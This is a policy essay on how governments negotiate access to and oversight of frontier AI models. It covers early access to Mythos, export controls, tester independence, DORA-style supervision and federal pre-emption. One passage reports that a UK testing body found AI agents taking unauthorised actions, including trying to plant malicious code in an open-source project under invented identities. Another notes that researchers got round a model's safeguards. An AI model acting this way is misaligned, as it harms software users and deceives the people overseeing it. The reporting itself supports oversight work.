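An agency has the most bargaining power before it depends on a model, so it could lose that power if it phases in the vendor's duties. It can avoid this by putting every duty in the first contract and delaying only when some of them begin. For example, the vendor might have to name its models, protect data and report incidents from the first day, set up automatic logs by month 6 and deliver an independent audit by month 12. A system whose failure could kill people shouldn't get the extra time, because the agency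 needs the audit before anyone uses it.

Vendors may try to avoid or delay complying with a new rule by signing long contracts before it takes effect, repeatedly asking for extensions, or calling a full service a pilot. The agency can apply the rule to option years as well as new contracts, and limit a pilot's length and number of users. It can also refuse to give more staff access to the system until the vendor has met its next deadline, which gives the vendor a reason to finish its audit on time.

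## Keeping access to the most capable models

An agency that imposes only light conditions on AI firms can still wait months for the newest model. In 2026 developers began releasing some models, or their strongest cyber functions, to selected users first. A government therefore has to negotiate early access separately from price, audits and reports.

### Who got the new models first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners use the model for defensive security work and share what they learn where they can. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for early use. After that, partners pay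 $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they enter and $125 per million the model writes. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI also vets users of its strongest cyber tools. In April it showed a cyber model to about 50 US government specialists, whose agencies had to apply for access the same way commercial customers did, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and the version it then released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests, The Free Press Journal reported. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according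 to 9to5Google. UK AISI, Britain's testing body, was testing Argon by 12 October under a voluntary agreement, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The table compares access for US bodies, UK AISI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model and release date | United States | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | National Security Agency had access | Tested it before release | Offered access in late May |
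| Mythos 5, 9 June | Approved organisations, from 26 June after a two-week suspension | Tested it | Testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Selected organisations | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Commerce Department's testers have a pre-release agreement with OpenAI | Tested it before public release | Testing it by 11 September |

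ENISA seems never to have used Mythos Preview, since it received the successor model. Some European organisations may have had the earlier version, because the June expansion reportedly included partners in seven EU countries. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's launch.

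### Why the EU waited for Mythos

ENISA began testing a Mythos model 156 days after Anthropic announced the first one. Anthropic offered access about seven weeks after the announcement, and the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). One open question was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while ENISA used the model, as Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports. An agency that handles reports of unpatched flaws has good reason to settle that question before it starts testing, even if this takes time.

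The US export order of 12 June then interrupted the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain even after the order ended. Because the negotiations and US policy overlapped, the public record doesn't show how many days each added to the delay. None of these accounts cites the EU's AI Act as a cause.

Such a wait matters most in cyber defence, because defenders have to find flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months. On that forecast, an agency that started in April had about 8 to 14 months to find and repair flaws, while ENISA had about 3 to 9. Anthropic has an interest in making early access look valuable, but even if other companies took longer than it predicted, ENISA would still have five months less than an agency that started in April.

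### Does demanding oversight delay access?

Some companies and commentators argue that states which regulate AI firms more strictly get new products later. There are clear examples among consumer products.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | About two months after its launch in 180 other countries and territories | Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
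| Meta AI assistant, 2024–25 | About 11 months after its main expansion elsewhere | Irish privacy regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | About five months after the US launch | Apple objected to EU competition rules |

The Bard case is the simplest. The regulator asked for an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google launched Bard after supplying information and making changes. Meta and Apple had more choice. Meta eventually launched an assistant that it said was not trained on EU users' data, so the regulator's objection didn't rule out every version of the product. Apple judged for itself what the competition rules would require. A company that dislikes a rule may also hold back a product to put pressure on the regulator, and outsiders can rarely tell how much this motive contributed.

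These rules governed products for the public. There seems to be no public case of a developer withholding a model because a government customer asked for audit rights or incident reports. This is weak evidence that developers don't do this, because negotiations over government contracts are mostly secret.

The Mythos releases are a better test of whether stricter regulation reduces access, because Britain regulates AI developers more lightly than the EU does. In April, UK AISI had Mythos Preview and ENISA didn't, which is consistent with that claim. But UK AISI was also a specialist testing institute that had worked with Anthropic for years, and Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Britain's lighter rules didn't help in September, when UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so nationality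 mattered more than regulation for access to that model.

The US government asked for more than either and got access first. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer certain frontier models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The United States can make such demands because the developers are on its territory and need its approval in other matters. Developers could leave out a small country that made the same demand.

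### Delays caused by export policy and security

US policy also delayed access for people who had not been accused of overregulating. The June export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer and covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5, GovCon Wire reports.

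The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of the extra safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The order therefore had some security basis, but if Anthropic is right, a ban on all foreign users looks excessive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

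Britain's loss of access in September probably had a similar cause. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities judged them secure. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of US policy. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

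Developers also decide who gets access. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it hadn't yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. This also put the company in charge of a scarce product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. OpenAI, by contrast, limited the release of GPT-5.6 while it worked with Washington. Its head, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as teiss reports.

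A government can protect its access a little by contract. It can require the developer to offer it each new model no later than comparable customers get it, and to explain any delay in writing, naming the law, security problem or business decision responsible. The clause can't override a US export order, but it would let the government see whether its own conditions were causing the delay and, if so, change them.

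### What a government can offer in return

Expert testing is the most obvious thing a government can offer in return for early access. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic has used findings from government testers to change its safeguards. Testing helps developers most before release, when they can still fix what the testers find.

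Governments also have threat intelligence, secure facilities and knowledge of their own networks. Few private testers have classified information about who might use the attack methods they study. CAISI, the US testing body, now has pre-release access to models from five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

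Faster security approval may be worth even more. For example, a developer that expects to earn $2 million a month from classified work would earn $30 million more if approval took three months instead of 18. The state would pay only for the extra reviewers. It should keep the security standard unchanged and offer faster approval on published terms to every developer that accepts early testing, so that the offer does not become a favour officials can withdraw.

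The exchange that followed the June export order was less equal. On the day the US government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised it earlier access to models, prompt reports of serious ways round the company's safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers and "a significant compute allocation" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Many of these promises are useful and build on earlier cooperation, but a developer whose products the state has just blocked can't easily refuse. Anthropic itself asked for regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

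### When the tester becomes lenient

Like a private evaluator, a government testing office may soften its findings to keep its access. It also has to worry that a harsh report could keep other parts of government from getting a model they want.

UK AISI hasn't obviously done so. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in August the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The institute had switched on internet access and removed the usual cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe ordinary use. Anthropic accepted that failures in its model's behaviour and in security controls had contributed.

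A few weeks later UK AISI lost access to the next model. The reported US policy explains this better than retaliation does, since it also applied to OpenAI and nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave no public explanation, so a tester in that position can't rule out retaliation. British ministers were much more guarded than their testers. They never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and the Cabinet Office stressed its close work with Anthropic.

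CAISI's position is also awkward because it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. When Anthropic announced that the controls were over, it promised staff and computing power to government testers and reported that CAISI researchers had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well be right, but a favourable finding might look like part of the settlement. A developer might also hesitate to show CAISI a weakness that the department could use to justify another ban.

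Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute dependent on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Mandatory testing would remove the tester's need to please the developer. It would work best in a large market, because a developer could skip a small one to avoid the test. A British law also couldn't compel an American firm to break a US export order.

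### Separating the buyer from the tester

Even while testing stays voluntary, a government can reduce the pressure on testers to be lenient by giving the office that buys models no say over the testers' budget, promotions or publications. Britain links buying and testing more closely. In July 2025 its technology department, which houses UK AISI, signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered AI in public services, investment in data centres and technical cooperation with the institute. Combining the three makes agreement easier, but a quarrel over test results could then threaten the plans for public services and data centres.

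The United States separated similar roles after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010. Until then, the Minerals Management Service alone had leased offshore drilling sites, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. The Interior Department split these jobs among three bodies. The reform shows that a government can separate such roles in an industry it depends on, but not that the separation made drilling safer.

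A government that has one office test AI models and another buy them could adopt three rules. The testing office would decide what to test and when to publish the results, leaving out security details that must stay secret. If the buying office used a model despite a poor result, a senior official would explain why in writing. If a developer refused access after an unfavourable report, the testing office would tell the legislature, so that refusing would hurt the developer politically.

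The testing office should also record any computing power or staff that a developer supplies. Developer staff can explain how to run a model, but they shouldn't choose the tests or write the conclusions. Testers who are separate from the buying office see less of the model's everyday use, but the buying office can make up for this by telling them about faults as they appear.

### Smaller states and joint purchasing

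A small state has less to offer a developer. For most partners in the June expansion, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. A health ministry serving five million people would not reach that figure by itself. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the expansion included partners in New Zealand, Switzerland and Belgium, so a small country can still have an organisation that many others rely on.

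Small states also benefit without using the model. When a software company fixes a flaw that Mythos found, every government running that software gets the update. This doesn't help with software that a government wrote for itself, which nobody else will check.

States that buy together can make it profitable for a developer to serve them. Suppose, for illustration, that a secure service for governments costs a developer $4 million a year to run and support, and that each of ten states would pay $1 million a year. The developer would lose $3 million a year if it served only one state. Serving all ten would bring in $10 million, and even if the extra states added $2 million to its costs, it would make $4 million.

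The states could also share one testing centre, which would need only one set of specialists and one security approval for its premises. A developer worried about leaks might prefer this to sending a powerful cyber model to ten ministries. Each state could bring its own software to the centre for checking.

Joint buying can be slow because every member has to agree on the terms. ENISA negotiated for a bloc of 27 countries and still waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer, though US policy caused part of the delay. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that the EU began its joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines later than Britain and the United States began buying theirs, but eventually secured enough doses. It also found that the European Commission had little leverage when manufacturers delivered late.

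A group of states can save time by agreeing on minimum terms before a new model appears and letting one lead buyer negotiate within them. Members should remain free to buy separately if the lead buyer misses a deadline, such as 60 days. They should also ask for the contract to include delivery dates and a remedy for late access. These terms would avoid part of the problem the auditors described.

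A group outside the United States can't use its buying power to get around an American export order. For work that can't stop, its members therefore need a model from elsewhere or one whose weights they already hold. ENISA is also testing models from the French developer Mistral, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). For an essential service, a model that is weaker than Mythos but stays available could be the better choice. The group could still bargain for the strongest model for the tasks that need it.

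## Making oversight outlast the contract and the government

A government that has negotiated audits, incident reports and early access can lose them all when a contract ends or a new minister takes office. How long a duty lasts depends mainly on who can undo it and whose agreement they need. The table starts with the easiest to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What stands in the way | Example |
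|---|---|---|---|
| Company's promise | The company | Its reputation | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
| Signed accord | Any company that signed | Its reputation and the government's displeasure | White House accord, 2026 |
| Agency's temporary rule | The agency | Very little, for future contracts | The GSA's AI clause |
| Contract term | Both parties together | The other party's consent, until the contract ends | OpenAI's surveillance term |
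| Regulation | The agency that made it | Public comment, written reasons, the courts | Federal Acquisition Regulation |
| Statute with its own regulator | The legislature | A vote, usually in two chambers | EU supervision of banks' technology suppliers |

Anthropic's scaling policy describes the safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable. It once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, but a rewritten policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer may achieve little by pausing alone, but a government that had counted on the pledge had no say in the change and no remedy. California's SB 53 makes such changes more visible, though developers don't need anyone's permission to make them. A large developer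 that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Executive orders are about as easy to undo as an agency's temporary rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The GSA could withdraw its AI clause at any time, because formal rulemaking is still to come. Contracts that already contain the clause would keep it until they ended or the parties removed it, so a contract term is more durable than the temporary rule behind it.

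To repeal an ordinary US regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will survive in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't adequately explained its decision. Procurement regulations are less secure. The government set aside much of its old purchasing rulebook before formal comments on the new one began.

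A legislature can postpone or weaken a statute without repealing it. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review. Officials can also leave a statute unenforced, though this is harder if the statute has its own regulator with a budget and a duty to publish. But a duty that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, so it makes sense to put lasting duties, such as submitting to an audit, in a statute and leave details, such as the format of logs, to regulations and contracts.

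### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the results.

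The accord has no penalty for a company that does none of this. Business Standard points out that it also has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The signatories are to agree on standards among themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The law firm notes that President Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023.

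On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Nothing initially gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It has since taken some part in carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the task force's members met the signatories and the White House announced the first deadlines.

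| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to have a board committee review compliance |

Dated milestones let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor, but outsiders may learn little else because none of the milestones requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against firms that deceive consumers, might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to comply, but openly leaving the accord would not be deceptive.

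The government gave up very little innovation or access under the accord, and the companies agreed to it within weeks of the summer's incidents. It would be most useful as a draft for legislation, because the companies would struggle to argue that duties they had already accepted were unworkable. Crowell & Moring report that the accord includes an acknowledgement that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

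### Duties that follow the firm

Unlike purchasing rules, some newer laws apply to developers whoever their customers are.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits. This would help the benefits agency that buys its tool from a 200-person firm, because that firm cannot make the developer accept an audit. The agency would still need to see the report, or at least enough of it to know which models and practices the auditor examined.

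Two California laws signed in October 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating auditors. This process matters most when someone is required to hire an auditor, so the California and Illinois laws could strengthen each other. An early version of SB 813 also offered developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body certified their models. That would have encouraged developers to submit to checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

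The European Commission has the strongest powers of this kind. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have longer to comply (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*).

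The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. This limit can lag far behind the current revenue of a fast-growing firm. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million, which the firm earned every 18 hours in the third quarter of that year. A fine imposed in 2027 could be many times larger, because it would be based on 2026 revenue. Withdrawing a model would hurt the developer more, but European governments would lose the model too.

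Such laws also strengthen contracts. Okoro and Radeljić describe how EU customers pass the AI Act's requirements on to foreign suppliers through questionnaires, audit clauses and duties to report incidents. If the law already requires a developer to produce a document, an agency can ask for it too with very little extra work for the developer.

### The EU's supervision of banks' technology suppliers

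The closest working model for a government that depends on AI firms comes from finance. Banks in the EU had come to depend on a few technology companies for much of their business. A single bank could rarely change a large cloud company's standard terms, and supervisors couldn't easily see how many banks would be in trouble if one supplier failed. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, addresses both problems.

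It starts with the banks' own contracts. If a technology service supports a critical function, the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor must all have the right to inspect the supplier. The contract must also require the supplier to keep working for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere, and the bank must write and test an exit plan. Every bank, insurer and investment firm covered by the law needs these terms, so a supplier that refuses them risks losing a whole industry instead of one customer. This solves the problem American agencies have when each asks separately for an audit right.

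Each firm also keeps a register of its technology contracts and important subcontractors, and reports it to its supervisor. Supervisors can then see when many banks depend on the same company, even if most of them buy its service through another supplier.

#### Which suppliers count as critical

The third part of DORA puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which suppliers are critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that they have to apply four criteria:

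- how badly the supplier's failure would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- how far those firms rely on it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The authorities start with the data in the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They tell a supplier that they intend to designate it and give it six weeks to reply. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no such chance before calling it a supply-chain risk. DORA's designation also has the opposite effect, because it brings a supplier under supervision while banks keep using it.

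The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators and telecommunications firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on it, although banks can buy their models through the listed cloud companies.

#### What the supervisors can do

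One of the three authorities becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer (RegTech Analyst, *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so it would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is about half a per cent of its annual turnover. The same firm could owe up to €1.1 billion under the AI Act.

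A supplier that merely rejects a recommendation doesn't face the charge, but it has 60 days to explain its refusal. If the overseer finds the explanation inadequate, it can publicise the refusal. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. This is the strongest penalty, and it is credible only if the banks can manage without the supplier.

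The designations show that supervisors can build the registers and agree on a list across 27 countries, but not that supervision has made any supplier more reliable. A single outage, or a year without one, would be weak evidence for or against that.

#### Britain's version

In Britain the Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as critical if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then supervise the supplier under rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. The regulators can investigate a supplier, give it directions, censure it publicly or restrict what it sells to financial firms, but they can't fine it.

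A year later the Treasury still hadn't designated any supplier, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. DORA makes supervisory authorities responsible for designating suppliers and requires a list of those designated. The British law leaves more to ministers, who can keep it inactive without repealing it.

#### When the customer is a state

A separate authority supervises both a bank and the cloud company it depends on, and can order the bank to stop using a service even if the bank wants to continue. A government that depends on an AI firm also writes the rules for that firm. If one government office orders the defence ministry to stop using an unsafe model, the government itself bears the loss, and a minister may overrule the office. The danger of treating a supplier too harshly is also greater, because a government in a dispute can use export controls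 and security designations against the supplier as well as taking its business elsewhere, as a bank could.

The EU has a mild form of this conflict. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the same summer that the Commission gained the power to fine Anthropic. The two bodies are separate, but both serve the EU, which wanted access.

DORA also covers a narrower danger, mainly services that stop working or lose data. An AI model can run without interruption and still give bad advice or break into someone else's system. Uptime figures and exit plans won't reveal these failures, so a version of DORA for governments would need testing powers like the Commission's.

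DORA's register, compulsory contract terms and published criteria carry over best. Suppose 12 of a government's 100 agencies have contracts with one developer. A register that includes subcontractors might show that another 33 use the developer's models inside other products, and that eight of these 45 agencies would have to stop essential work if the models failed. The government could then justify supervising the developer directly, which it could hardly do from the 12 contracts alone. A body outside the departments that buy AI should designate developers for direct supervision, and only the legislature should be able to abolish that body.

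Supervision can also reduce a country's access to AI. Critical suppliers under DORA pay fees that cover their supervisors' costs, and one based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months or financial firms have to stop using it. A cloud company with thousands of European customers will comply, but a frontier developer might not do the same for one small country. Small states therefore have a reason to supervise jointly, as the EU's members do.

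### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States, the states have passed most of the laws that bind AI developers directly. The technology industry and the Trump administration want federal law to override, or pre-empt, many of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) trace most of the attempts at pre-emption.

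| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Pre-emption in the 2026 defence bill | Negotiators left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Created a Justice Department task force to sue states; cut some broadband funds for states with "onerous" laws |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
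| July 2026 | Proposed FTC statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | FTC sought comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | One sponsor is rewriting it |

None of these had become a statute by the end of November 2026, but pressure can work without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not fully explain the replacement, since the state had already postponed the original act.

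The FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would have left states free to set conditions on what they buy. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

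Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that differing state laws hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA's economist estimated that pre-empting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The complaint that state laws duplicate each other is better founded, since a developer may have to report one incident under several rules.

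A good federal law could remove that duplication, but pre-empting state laws would leave oversight to the government that depends most on the developers. California's and New York's agencies don't use Claude or ChatGPT for military operations, so they have less to lose from a dispute and can keep enforcing their laws when federal policy changes. The original bill's bar would have lasted three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that this is "a lifetime in AI". A federal minimum that states may exceed would preserve a second enforcer, though companies would still face some differences between states.

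### The 2027 defence bill

Congress can also write lasting conditions into the annual defence bill, one of the few bills it passes every year. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, its future was still uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

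Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, summarises the two drafts as they stood in July. Several provisions would make good purchasing practice a legal duty. One would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents. Another would require competition for AI models, protect the government's exclusive rights to its data and prevent lock-in. A third would make the Pentagon report other transaction agreements publicly, as it does its other contracts. If that had been law in 2025, the public might have learned more about that July's agreements without a lawsuit.

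The House draft would stop the defence secretary from interrupting a contractor's progress payments without evidence or a breach of the law, and from withholding them for more than 60 days after the contractor has corrected the problem. That would protect suppliers from arbitrary pressure but make withholding payment a weaker penalty. The drafts would also let the Pentagon ban and remove certain AI platforms. That power should come with notice and a chance to reply, which Anthropic didn't get.

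The 2026 act already contains a small protection against political use. WilmerHale reports that the act's section on AI testing in the intelligence agencies does not authorize officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This isn't a general ban, because it limits only the powers granted by that section.

### Regulatory capture

A statute can stay in force for decades but stop working if its regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because they can shape it to keep competitors out. Some AI company leaders have asked Washington for regulation. They may sincerely fear the technology, but a large developer can afford an audit that a new rival can't, so these leaders' support for a rule is poor evidence of its merit.

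A regulator that lacks expertise can come to depend on the industry it oversees, even if the industry does it no favours. For years the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee concluded that this delegation had weakened the agency's oversight. An AI regulator that let developers' staff design its tests would run the same risk.

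Studies of staff who later join the industry give mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later defended companies had generally been tougher before they left, perhaps to show their skill. A ban on hiring from developers would therefore be a mistake, particularly when so few people can do the work. A waiting period before staff move to a firm they have supervised would remove the most direct temptation.

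The White House's task force shows how close the government and AI firms already are. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, advises the president on AI. Huang also signed the accord. The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, oversees intelligence agencies that use AI models, and another member, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the assessment used to exclude it. Only one of the four, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, runs an agency that mainly polices companies. The task force can coordinate policy, but it would make a poor regulator because it might be too lenient with suppliers its members need and too harsh with one they have quarrelled with.

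Capture is easier to allege than to prove. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues cite, the agents continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce replied that it had followed proper procedure. Prosecutors do handle smuggling cases, so the sequence alone doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the transfer. If the law had required Commerce to record its contacts with companies and publish its reasons for transferring a case, Congress could have checked whether Nvidia did.

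A regulator that depends on yearly funding can lose its staff even if its statute stays intact. Fees like DORA's protect a regulator from budget cuts by the legislature, provided the law sets the formula and no firm can reduce its fee by complaining.

### Review dates

Even an honest regulator can find itself enforcing an obsolete rule. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model as capable as one that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and would fall outside both laws. The same threshold might cover a specialised model that used a lot of computing but posed little danger.

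One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest one to two years for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so that Congress has to return to them. Sunset clauses suit rules that could hamper a military operation if they turned out to be wrong. They are riskier for basic duties, because a busy or divided legislature may let a useful rule expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up voluntary sharing of cyberthreat information between companies and the government, expired on 30 January 2026 and was still awaiting renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

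If a duty expires every two years and each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing the legislature in time, the duty has only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of lasting ten years without a gap. Firms that dislike the duty would also know when to lobby against it.

A review clause avoids this by requiring someone to reconsider the rule while it stays in force. DORA requires the Commission to review the law, including the criteria for critical suppliers, by January 2028. But a government can ignore a review, so the law should name the reviewer, require the review to be published and oblige the government to respond.

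An oversight body also has to last long enough to learn from its work. The 2026 defence act created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI that must report by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before reporting. A separate team has until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing the Pentagon's models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems, by which time many of today's models will be out of use.

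For AI, the duties to submit to audits, report incidents and help customers leave could stay in force indefinitely. The regulator could revisit the computing threshold and the list of dangerous capabilities every year, after public comment. The old versions would apply until it adopted new ones.
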